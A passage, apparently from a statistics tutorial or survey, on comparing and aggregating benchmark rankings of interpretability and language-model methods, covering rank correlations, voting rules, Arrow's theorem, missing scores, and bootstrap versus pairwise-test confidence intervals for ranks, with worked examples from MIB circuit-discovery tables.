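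The choice of what to redraw can matter a lot. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes to a company, and compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on 33 real changes from four sources. The rank correlation was 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving out any one model never lowered it below 0.90, but leaving out one of the four sources lowered it to 0.73. Varying only the models would have made the agreement look much more secure than it was.

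Circuit discovery tables usually have too few methods for a useful bootstrap, and the methods are often closely related. Leaving out one method at a time is a simple substitute. For the two IOI columns (GPT-2 and Llama), tau is 0.73 with all six methods. It rises to 1.00 without EAP (mean), which is in both discordant pairs, and falls to 0.60 when NAP or either one of the EAP-IG methods is left out. For IOI on GPT-2 against MCQA on Llama, leaving out one method gives a tau between −0.40 and 0.20. The two ranges don't overlap, so no single method accounts for the difference between the comparisons. A claim about other tasks would need more than these three columns.

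### Interpretability and steering in sparse autoencoders

The best-powered use of tau on interpretability methods comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who asked whether SAEs with more understandable features are also better for *steering*. Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE two scores:

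- **Interpretability.** A language model writes a description of a feature from examples and then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.
- **Steering.** A language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one bad rating pulls it down sharply.

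Across 90 SAEs (4,005 pairs), Kendall's tau-b between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The scores are correlated, but too weakly to justify choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

The strength of the link varied between groups. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features at a time, and −0.22 among those with about 520. It ranged from −0.20 to 0.42 between architectures and from 0.22 to 0.46 between language models. The intervals printed beside these results come from shuffling the scores, so they centre on zero and show the range of tau expected if there were no link. The group of 15 SAEs with a tau of −0.22 has a printed interval of −0.39 to 0.37. Because −0.22 lies well inside that interval, there is no good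 evidence that the link reverses among denser SAEs.

Wang and colleagues interpret the weak correlation between interpretability and steering scores (tau = 0.298) as a gap between interpretability and usefulness, but part of that gap may be noise. Each SAE was scored on 100 of its own features, so different SAEs had to express different concepts, and only five instructions were held out for the final steering score. Unless both scores are measured again on new features and instructions, we cannot tell how far this tau is below the highest value possible given the noise.

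They also developed a better way of choosing which features to steer with, and report that the link disappears once they use it, with tau falling to −0.07 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). But this second tau compares interpretability with the percentage improvement in each SAE's steering score, not with the new score itself. An SAE that starts with a low score can more easily gain a large percentage, and the less interpretable SAEs tended to start lower. This alone would push tau down, so the result does not show that interpretability stops mattering for the best steering features. Testing that would require a tau between interpretability and the steering scores after selection.

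## Combining many task results into one ranking

When methods rank differently across tasks, a benchmark needs a *rank aggregation* rule to combine the rankings into one. Two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same scores, as happens with MIB's CMD table.

### Five rules and what they assume

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) borrows from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. It treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. In MIB, the eleven columns are the voters and the six methods are the candidates.

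*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a rule *ordinal* if it uses only the order of the candidates on each task, and *cardinal* if it also uses the sizes of the scores. The first rule below is cardinal and the others are ordinal.

- **Mean score.** Average each method's scores over the columns. This assumes that a difference of 0.1 means as much in one column as in another.
- **Mean rank.** Average each method's places instead. The *Borda count*, which gives a method one point for every rival it beats in every column, produces the same order. Both assume that one place matters equally everywhere, whether the scores behind it are close or far apart.
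- **Pairwise majority.** Put A above B if A beats B in more columns than B beats A. A method that beats every rival this way is a *Condorcet winner*. The rule ignores the size of each win.
- **Kemeny order.** For each possible order of the methods, count how many times a column puts a pair the other way round. The Kemeny order has the lowest count. This assumes that every reversed pair is equally bad.
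- **Bradley–Terry strengths.** Give each method a strength θ, and choose the strengths that best fit the observed wins if A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same formula on another scale. The model assumes that one number per method explains all its results, and that the results are independent.

Most benchmarks rank methods by their mean score. The mean's main weakness, as *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) points out, is that a task with much larger scores than the rest largely decides the ranking. CPR has a mild form of this problem. Its scores run from 0.68 to 3.20 on IOI for Gemma but from 0.26 to 0.98 on ARC Challenge, so the IOI scores for Gemma have more influence on the average.

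The rules often give similar rankings. Colombo and colleagues found a tau of 0.92 between the mean-score and mean-rank orders of 105 systems on GLUE, and 0.82 for 15 systems on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) report a much lower tau of 0.41 for 30 GLUE systems, although the top seven were the same under both rules. They also found that the human baseline on GLUE ranked 15th by mean score but second when they counted only first places, so whether language models had overtaken people depended partly on the rule.

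### Two winners from one table

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average CMD over the eleven columns, 0.068 against 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. But EAP-IG-activations has the better score in four columns and the worse score in three, with four ties. These are the seven columns where the two methods differ:

| Task and model | Better method | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen | EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 |
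| IOI, Gemma | EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 |
| MCQA, Qwen | EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 |
| MCQA, Llama | EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 |
| MCQA, Gemma | EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | EAP-IG-inputs | 0.19 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | EAP-IG-inputs | 0.15 |

EAP-IG-inputs leads on the mean only because of the two ARC columns for Llama. Over the other nine columns, EAP-IG-activations has the better average, 0.041 compared with 0.047 for EAP-IG-inputs.

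The ties come from rounding to two decimals, since scores with more digits would almost never be exactly equal. Rounding can make two different scores equal but cannot reverse their order, so the seven columns above would keep their winners if more digits were reported. The four ties could go either way, so the count could end anywhere between 8–3 for EAP-IG-activations and 7–4 for EAP-IG-inputs. Rounding cannot reverse the order of the means, because it changes each mean by at most 0.005, and so their difference by at most 0.01, while the observed difference is 0.026.

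Here are the top three under each rule, counting a tie as half a win:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | EAP-IG-inputs (0.068) | EAP (CF) (0.075) | EAP-IG-activations (0.095) |
| Mean rank, Bradley–Terry | EAP-IG-activations (2.05) | EAP-IG-inputs (2.09) | EAP (CF) (2.14) |
| Pairwise majority, Kemeny | EAP-IG-activations | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP (CF) |

EAP-IG-activations is third on the mean score and yet a Condorcet winner. Every rule puts EAP (mean) fourth, NAP-IG fifth and NAP sixth.

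Counting columns also has a problem, because it gives IOI four votes and arithmetic one. Rofin and colleagues suggest weighting the columns so that each group of related columns has one vote in total. The winner then depends on whether ARC is counted as one task or two, which the scores don't determine. If ARC is one task, EAP-IG-activations still wins, by 1.17 votes to 1.00. If ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are separate tasks, EAP-IG-inputs wins by 1.83 to 1.17.

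The mean, unlike the counts, reflects the size of each win and loss. EAP-IG-activations wins its columns by tiny amounts and loses two by a lot, and that matters to someone who wants to avoid a bad circuit. But both large losses come from one model on one kind of question, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has a well-known defect: it may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose three tasks rank three methods like this:

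| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Any ranking of the three methods must contradict at least one of these majorities. The Kemeny rule doesn't produce a single best ranking, because the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each disagree with the task rankings on four pairs in total and so tie.

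Cycles occur in real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on 57 exam subjects using measures such as accuracy, response time and answer length, counting each measure as one vote. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of these three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The paper found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects by searching different sets of three measures.

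Cycles were much rarer overall. Across 83 sets of models and every set of three to six measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three measures, the figure was 100% when all of them measured accuracy and 81% when two measured efficiency. So cycles are mainly a risk when the measures assess different things. MIB's six methods have no cycle on either CPR or CMD, but combining both scores with running time would make a cycle more likely.

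In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every ordinal rule has some defect of this kind. With at least three methods and two tasks, no ordinal rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It returns a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the tasks' rankings are.
2. If every task puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
3. The final order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two. Arrow called this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
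4. No single task always decides the result.

The three-task cycle helps to explain why. If a rule meets the third condition and treats all tasks and all methods alike, it must handle every two-to-one split in the same way. If the majority wins, the rule ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. If the minority wins, the cycle runs backwards. If every two-to-one split is a tie, the rule fails when three tasks rank the methods B-A-C, A-C-B and A-B-C. A ties with B and B ties with C, so A should tie with C, but the second condition puts A above C because all three tasks do. Arrow's proof also covers rules that treat tasks unequally.

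The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because its first condition requires the rule to handle every possible pattern of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns in which majority voting meets all the other conditions. One is *single-peakedness*, where the models fit along a line, such as small to large. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces no cycles. The mean score also avoids the theorem, because it uses the sizes of the scores, but this requires treating them as comparable.

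### How a weak method can reorder strong ones

Mean rank always gives a ranking, but it violates the third condition. A method's rank in a column is one plus the number of methods above it, so adding a new method moves an existing one down a place in every column where the new method beats it. If the new method beats A in more columns than it beats B, A's mean rank worsens by more than B's, even if the new method ranks well below both overall.

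MIB's CMD scores are close enough for this to matter. Suppose someone submits a seventh method that scores 0.01 worse than EAP (mean) in every column. It would still beat EAP-IG-activations in the two ARC columns for Llama, EAP-IG-inputs in one of them, and EAP (CF) in neither:

| Method | Sum of ranks, six methods | Sum of ranks, seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 22.5 | 24.5 |
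| EAP-IG-inputs | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| EAP (CF) | 23.5 | 23.5 |

The order of the top three would reverse even though their scores stayed the same. Ranking by pairwise majority or mean score would not change their order.

Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model to a ranking can change the order of the others. On one history subject, adding Llama-2 to 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although Llama-2 itself came last. They found similar changes in 44 of the 57 subjects. Zhang and Hardt studied eleven benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat other models, and searched for the set of weaker models that would most disturb the order of the top fifth. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half of the maximum possible distance.

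Random additions do less harm, but they can still change the ranking. Rofin and colleagues started with two random GLUE systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. The average was about 8 times for the Borda count, 2.8 for the *Copeland rule*, and zero for the mean score. The Copeland rule ranks each system by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number it loses to.

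Bradley–Terry strengths share this weakness when the table is complete. The best-fitting strengths make each method's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, a stronger method always has more expected wins, so the order of strengths is the order of total wins, which is the Borda order. The strengths also estimate how often one method beats another.

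### Meta-Rank

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, introduced Meta-Rank, a leaderboard for feature attribution built on a similar idea. It compares eight methods that produce heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output: Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLift, Deconvolution, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM.

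The classifiers were six convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121). The images came from four datasets: satellite photographs (NWPU-RESISC45), food (Food-101), scenes (Places-365) and general objects (ImageNet). The benchmark uses 13 of the possible network-dataset pairs.

Two protocols test each heatmap by removing pixels and tracking the network's accuracy. *Most relevant first* removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy falls quickly if the heatmap is good. *Least relevant first* removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy stays high for longer if the heatmap is good. Both protocols rank methods by the area under the accuracy curve. Applying both to 13 pairs gives 26 test cases.

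The rankings varied a great deal between cases. The researchers measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which like tau runs from −1 to 1, and called it strong above 0.8:

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal protocol | 9 | 0 |

ROAD, an alternative removal technique designed to make the two protocols agree, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels. In a test on four cases, none of the correlations was strong.

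Rankings hardly changed between checkpoints, the saved versions of a network at different stages of training. For ResNet-18 on the satellite images, the ranking after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) differed in only one respect from those after 100 and 150, and slightly more from the one after 50. These checkpoints all come from one training run, so they don't show whether a network trained from another seed would give the same ranking. The low correlations between networks and datasets are also reported without repeated runs for comparison, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

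To combine the 26 rankings, Meta-Rank first computes *P*, the share of cases in which method *p* beats method *q*. It converts this share to log-odds and looks for scores κ whose differences match them:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = L_{pq} = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the difference in strengths. A method that wins 13 of 26 cases has log-odds of 0, and one that wins 20 has log(20/6), or 1.20. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknown scores, and usually no set of scores satisfies them all. The least-squares solution, with the scores set to add up to zero, is each method's average log-odds, counting its comparison with itself as zero:

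$$\kappa_p = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{q} L_{pq}.$$

The published scores add up to zero, apart from rounding. Input×Gradient leads with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07, DeepLift with 1.08, four methods between −0.05 and −0.97, and Deconvolution with −3.97. On this scale, a lead of 0.25 means that Input×Gradient should beat Integrated Gradients in only about 56% of cases.

The formula fails if one method beats another in every case, because *P* is then 1 and the log-odds are infinite. With natural logarithms, the largest finite log-odds from 26 cases are log(25/1), or 3.22, so the lowest score the least-squares formula can give from finite log-odds is −⅞ × 3.22, or −2.82. Deconvolution's score of −3.97 is well below that, so it probably lost every case to at least one rival. If so, its score depends on whatever finite number replaced the infinite one.

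Meta-Rank's formula would also fail on MIB's CMD table, where one method beats the other 11–0 in eight of the 15 pairs. One common fix is to add half a win to each side, which gives log-odds of about 4.0 for a 26–0 result. Another is to fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the wins at once by maximum likelihood, which gives finite strengths unless some group of methods beats all the others in every column. No group does so in the CMD table, where NAP, in last place, beats NAP-IG once, NAP-IG beats EAP (mean) twice, and EAP (mean) beats EAP-IG-activations twice.

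### Missing cells

All the calculations so far used the six methods that have both a CPR and a CMD score in every column. Mueller and colleagues also tested three methods that have CMD scores in only three of the eleven columns. Exact activation patching and a variant of EAP that learns its replacement activations take too long to run on larger models. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns which connections to prune, needs too much memory. The missing scores are therefore mostly for the larger models, not spread at random.

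Averaging each method's available scores gives misleading results. UGS has a mean CMD of 0.087 over its three columns, better than the 0.095 of EAP-IG-activations over its eleven. But in the three columns they share, EAP-IG-activations averages 0.030 and is never worse than UGS. UGS looks better only because it has no scores in the columns where EAP-IG-activations did badly.

Majority rules can handle missing scores by comparing each pair of methods only on the columns where both have scores. UGS then loses to both EAP-IG methods, ties with EAP (CF) and beats the other three. This approach uses all the available scores, but some comparisons use very few columns. When Rofin and colleagues tried it on a video benchmark called VALUE, the human baseline beat every system, although the baseline had scores on only six of the eleven tasks.

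Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, fill in the missing results instead. When a system has no score, they treat every complete ranking that fits the known scores as equally likely. If *n* systems have scores, the missing one is equally likely to fall in any of *n* + 1 positions among them, so it beats the system in place *r* with probability *r*/(*n* + 1). They then apply the Borda count to these probabilities.

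In the CMD table, this gives UGS an expected rank of 4 out of 7 in each of its eight empty columns. Its mean rank over all eleven columns is 3.86, which puts it fourth, behind both EAP-IG methods and EAP (CF).

When Himmi and colleagues deleted scores from real benchmarks, this method stayed closer to its original ranking than ranking by mean score did, often by more than 0.1 in tau. But they deleted scores at random, and in MIB, which scores are missing depends on model size. Filling a gap with the middle rank also helps weak methods and hurts strong ones, so a team could improve its rank by leaving out columns where its method does badly. A safer report ranks only methods with complete scores and lists the others separately with their results on shared columns.

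### Choosing a rule, or publishing several

The best rule depends on what the ranking is for:

- The **mean score** suits a user who cares about the size of errors and accepts that the columns share a scale. In MIB, it rightly penalises EAP-IG-activations for its two large losses.
- **Mean rank** suits scores in different units. It also seems steadier when tasks drop out: Colombo and colleagues removed tasks at random and found that mean-rank orders changed less than mean-score orders. They compared each rule with its own full ranking, so this is evidence of stability and not of accuracy.
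- **Pairwise majority** suits a growing leaderboard, because new entries cannot change the result between two old ones.
- The **Kemeny order** suits a benchmark that has a majority cycle but must still publish one list. It matches the majority order when there is no cycle. Finding it is very slow for long lists, but six methods have only 720 possible orders.
- **Bradley–Terry strengths** suit tables where some pairs of methods have met more often than others, and readers who want to know how often one method beats another.

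If the columns agree on the order of the methods, the rules for combining them will too. Zhang and Hardt found that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree, the more its ranking can shift under changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they randomised some of a task's labels. This should keep the order of the models on that task but shrinks the differences between them, and so reduces the task's weight in the mean. The correlation between disagreement and the size of the shift was 0.96. The Python package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) calculates both quantities for any benchmark.

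No rule is best for every reader, and computing several from one score table takes almost no extra work. A paper could publish the mean-score, mean-rank and majority orders side by side and flag every pair of methods whose order depends on the rule. For majority voting, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the full order if it has no cycles, otherwise the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. In 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 had a full order, another 21 had a Condorcet winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

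For MIB's six methods, flagging would mark two of the 15 pairs on CMD, EAP-IG-activations against EAP-IG-inputs and against EAP (CF). On CPR it would mark only EAP (mean) against NAP, at the bottom of the table. EAP-IG-inputs comes first on CPR under all five rules, but on CMD only under the mean score.

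## Confidence intervals for ranks

The winner in MIB's CMD table depends on the aggregation rule, and even under a single rule, other prompts, seeds or tasks might have changed the order. The bootstrap is the usual way to compute a confidence interval for a rank, but it is unreliable when methods have nearly equal scores, and testing every pair of methods works better.

### The bootstrap, step by step

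The bootstrap uses the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. For ranks it works like this:

1. Choose the unit to redraw, such as prompts, seeds or tasks. Call the number of units *n*.
2. Draw *n* units from the data with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Recompute every method's score from that one draw.
4. Rank the methods.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
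6. For each method, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of its ranks. The range that remains is the 95% *percentile interval*.

Each draw should use the same prompts for all methods, because a hard prompt tends to lower all their scores together. Drawing prompts separately for each method would add noise that the real comparison does not contain.

The first step determines what the interval means:

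| Units redrawn | What stays fixed | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Circuits, seeds, tasks | The order of these circuits on similar prompts |
| Discovery and test prompts | Seeds, tasks | The order if someone reran the methods on the same tasks |
| Seeds | Prompts, tasks | The order under other random choices that the seeds control |
| Tasks | Models | The order of average scores over a population of tasks |

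Resampling only the test prompts takes little compute, but it holds each circuit fixed. Méloux and colleagues describe a circuit as the product of an estimation pipeline, from the sampled inputs to the threshold for keeping a connection. A bootstrap that compares discovery *methods* should therefore rerun discovery on every resample.

Prompt wording is another source of variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish between changes in a circuit caused by a new batch of prompts and those caused by rephrasing. They find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. MIB's arithmetic prompts use six templates, and resampling the prompts would only reuse those six, so a claim about other wordings requires resampling the templates.

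Resampling whole tasks already includes the noise from prompts, because each task's score contains that noise. But benchmarks have few tasks to resample.

### Redrawing MIB's four tasks

MIB has so few tasks that one can list every possible draw. First, average the CMD columns within each task, so that IOI does not get four votes. These are the averages for the three best methods, where lower is better:

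| Task | EAP (CF) | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Lead of inputs over activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.0625 | 0.0250 | 0.0200 | −0.0050 |
| Arithmetic | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| MCQA | 0.0800 | 0.0933 | 0.0833 | −0.0100 |
| ARC | 0.1100 | 0.1233 | 0.2367 | 0.1133 |
| Mean | 0.0656 | 0.0604 | 0.0850 | 0.0246 |

Drawing four tasks with replacement gives 4⁴ = 256 equally likely results. EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP-IG-activations in 175 of them, trails in 80 and ties in one.

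EAP-IG-inputs leads in every draw that includes ARC, because it gains at least 0.1133 from ARC and can lose at most 3 × 0.01 on the other three tasks. It leads on none of those other tasks, so it never leads in the 3⁴ = 81 draws without ARC, and it ties only in the draw made up entirely of arithmetic.

EAP-IG-inputs therefore leads in 68% of draws, which is the chance of drawing ARC at least once, 1 − (3/4)⁴. This is not the probability that EAP-IG-inputs is the better method. The figure would be the same whether the lead on ARC were 0.04 or 0.4. Treating the eleven columns as separate tasks would raise the figure to about 89%, because EAP-IG-inputs has a large lead in two of them.

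Ranking all six methods in each draw gives these counts:

| Method | First | Tied for first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (CF) | 90 | 4 | 92 | 70 | 0 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 86 | 1 | 154 | 15 | 0 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 75 | 5 | 5 | 170 | 1 |

The three methods come first about equally often, and each has a percentile interval of 1 to 3 for its rank. EAP (CF) comes first most often, even though EAP-IG-inputs has the best mean. But in 28 of its 90 wins, EAP (CF) leads by less than 0.001, and scores with more decimal places could reverse those wins.

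The other three methods each get an interval of a single rank, with EAP (mean) fourth, NAP-IG fifth and NAP sixth. These intervals are misleadingly narrow. The bootstrap only resamples the four tasks, and NAP-IG beats NAP on all of them, so it beats NAP in every draw. But if two methods were equally good and each task were a coin toss between them, one of them would still win all four tasks one time in eight. The bootstrap also understates the variance of a mean when *n* is small, by a quarter on average with four tasks.

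### Why the bootstrap fails at ties

More tasks would fix those problems but not the next one. Let θ be a method's true score, with higher scores better. A method's true rank is one plus the number of methods with a higher true score:

$$r_j = 1 + \sum_{k \ne j} \mathbf{1}\{\theta_k > \theta_j\}.$$

The bootstrap works well for an average, which changes only slightly when the data change slightly. It can be less reliable for a rank, which stays the same until two scores cross and then jumps.

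Suppose methods A and B have the same true score. A study measures A's lead as *D*, which is normally distributed noise with standard error *s*. New studies would rank A first half the time. But bootstrap draws centre on the measured lead *D* instead of the true lead of zero, so they rank A first with probability Φ(*D*/*s*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Since *D*/*s* is itself a standard normal variable, this probability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. More data would not help, because the typical size of *D* shrinks along with *s*.

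The interval is still valid when there are only two methods. It excludes one of the two ranks only when the probability falls below 0.025 or above 0.975, which happens 5% of the time, as it should. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) showed that the interval fails with more than two. PISA, the international school test, has used this kind of interval for the "range of ranks" it publishes for countries.

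*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) gives an example with five methods (generic variables in the paper) that have the same true score. Each should be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 5, so its rank should have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. If one method scores one standard error too high while the others score exactly their true values, its bootstrap ranks have a mean of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap therefore makes that method look better than it is and understates the uncertainty about its rank.

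Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same trouble. Hall and Miller show that the critical gap between two true scores is on the order of 1/√*n*, about the size of the noise. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, warn that the usual intervals may miss their intended *coverage* (the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true rank) when there are unknown ties or near ties.

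*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) reports simulations of bootstrap intervals meant to cover all the ranks at once 95% of the time. With ten nearly equal institutions, the intervals did so 37% of the time.

Neuhof and Benjamini compared the percentile bootstrap with intervals from pairwise tests, checking one model's rank at a time:

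| Method | Average coverage without ties | Average coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.984 | 0.661 |
| Pairwise tests | 0.999 | 0.984 |

These averages cover many simulated settings with intended coverage of 90% to 98%. In one group of settings, with 30 models at the 95% level, the bootstrap's coverage was 0.57 with 10 measurements per model and 0.58 with 200, so extra data barely helped. The definition of coverage is strict, because if two models tie for first, both have ranks 1 and 2, and an interval must contain both ranks to count as correct. A looser definition would raise the bootstrap's measured coverage.

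One way to repair the bootstrap, used by Hall and Miller, is to draw only *m* of the *n* units each time. The smaller draws are noisier, so the accidental gap between tied methods matters less. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, the ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that were more than 14 places wide on average. When they drew only 35.5% as many exams as each school had, the intervals were 58% wider. But *m* should be large while still being small relative to *n*, which is hard to do with MCQA's 50 test prompts.

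Xie and colleagues replace the jump in rank with a smooth change. Mogstad and colleagues object that this requires delicate choices about how much to smooth. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which ranks academic journals, uses smoothed ranks and then widens the intervals further to allow for near ties.

### Intervals from pairwise tests

A better approach works with the differences between scores, which do not jump. For a table of *M* methods, the interval for one method takes four steps:

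1. Test whether each rival is better than the method, and separately whether each rival is worse.
2. Correct each of these two sets of *M* − 1 tests for the number of tests, allowing an error of 2.5% per set.
3. Count the rivals that are significantly better, *b*, and those that are significantly worse, *w*.
4. Report the interval from 1 + *b* to *M* − *w*.

If every significant result is correct, at least *b* methods rank above this one and at least *w* below it, so the interval must contain the true rank. The interval can miss the true rank only if some test gives a false positive, so keeping the probability of any false positive below 5% gives at least 95% coverage. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) state this as a theorem in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*. Ties need no special treatment, because a test of two equal methods will usually find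 no difference and leave both orders open.

Neuhof and Benjamini use *Holm's procedure* for the correction. It sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/*K*, the next with α/(*K* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. All the p-values before that one are significant. The procedure is valid under any dependence between the tests, which matters here because every test involves the same method.

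Here is the calculation for EAP-IG-inputs, using the four task averages as the data. The tests are paired t-tests, which compare the average difference between two methods with its standard error. Each p-value is one-sided, for EAP-IG-inputs being better than the rival:

| Rival | p-value | Holm threshold | Significantly worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 0.0031 | 0.025/5 = 0.0050 | Yes |
| EAP (mean) | 0.0059 | 0.025/4 = 0.0063 | Yes |
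| NAP-IG | 0.0123 | 0.025/3 = 0.0083 | No, so stop |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.23 | – | No |
| EAP (CF) | 0.35 | – | No |

No rival is significantly better, so *b* = 0 and *w* = 2, and the interval runs from 1 to 4. The same procedure gives these intervals for all six methods (the last column is explained below):

| Method | Percentile bootstrap | Pairwise tests, one method | Pairwise tests, all methods at once |
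|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| EAP (CF) | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| EAP (mean) | 4 | 3–6 | 1–6 |
| NAP-IG | 5 | 2–6 | 1–6 |
| NAP | 6 | 6 | 2–6 |

These intervals are still optimistic. With four tasks, the t-test depends heavily on the differences being normally distributed, and four differences are too few to check this. A sign test avoids that assumption by counting only wins, but with four tasks its one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/16, so every method's interval would run from rank 1 to rank 6.

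Researchers can run the same tests within a single task, using prompts as the data, and MIB has hundreds of prompts for most tasks. CPR suits a paired test because every method on a given task and model has the same denominator. If researchers average *m* over prompts before taking the ratio, the difference between two methods' CPRs is an average of per-prompt differences divided by a constant. CMD takes an absolute value after that averaging, so the t-test doesn't apply directly. Tests on either metric need scores for individual prompts, which Mueller and colleagues do not print, but the leaderboard's operators could publish them with little effort.

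In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini point out that changing the tests changes which source of uncertainty the intervals describe. So the choice between prompts, seeds and tasks matters as much for these intervals as for the bootstrap.

### One method or all of them

Each interval in the table's third column has a 5% chance of missing its method's true rank. These intervals suit a reader who picked one method before seeing the results. They are unsuitable for scanning the whole table, because the chance that at least one of the six intervals is wrong could be as high as 30%. They are also unsuitable for judging whichever method came first, because its place at the top may be partly luck.

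*Simultaneous* intervals contain all the true ranks at once with 95% probability. They are computed by applying Holm's procedure to every comparison in the table together. Al Mohamad and colleagues note that correcting separately for each institution, as in the one-method intervals, is not enough. Six methods give 30 one-sided tests, so the first threshold is 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. In MIB, only EAP-IG-activations' win over NAP passes, with a p-value of 0.0004. This is the smallest p-value in the table, even though EAP-IG-activations has only the third-best mean, because its lead over NAP is similar on all four tasks.

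Assessing a claim that one method is best requires only a set of methods that contains the true best with 95% probability, not an interval of either kind for every method. With simultaneous intervals, this set consists of every method whose interval starts at 1. In MIB, that is every method except NAP. Mogstad and colleagues show how to build such a set directly, for the best method or for the top few, and the result can be smaller than the set from simultaneous intervals.

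The R package *csranks* (2024) computes confidence intervals for one rank or for all ranks, and confidence sets for the top few. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it assumes normality and does not suit small samples. It is therefore unsuitable for a table with four tasks.

### Rank prediction intervals for a new task

The intervals so far describe either one task or an average over tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini use the rank confidence intervals for the observed tasks to build a rank prediction interval for a new task.

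Suppose each of *N* observed tasks has a rank confidence interval for the method with an error rate of at most α_task, and imagine computing the same kind of interval for the new task. If all *N* + 1 tasks are independent draws from one population, the new task's lower limit is equally likely to have any position in the ordering of the *N* + 1 lower limits. The chance that it lies below the *k*-th smallest observed limit is therefore at most *k*/(*N* + 1). The same reasoning applies to the upper limits, counting down from the largest.

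Now choose a leaderboard-level error, α_board, and split it between the two ends:

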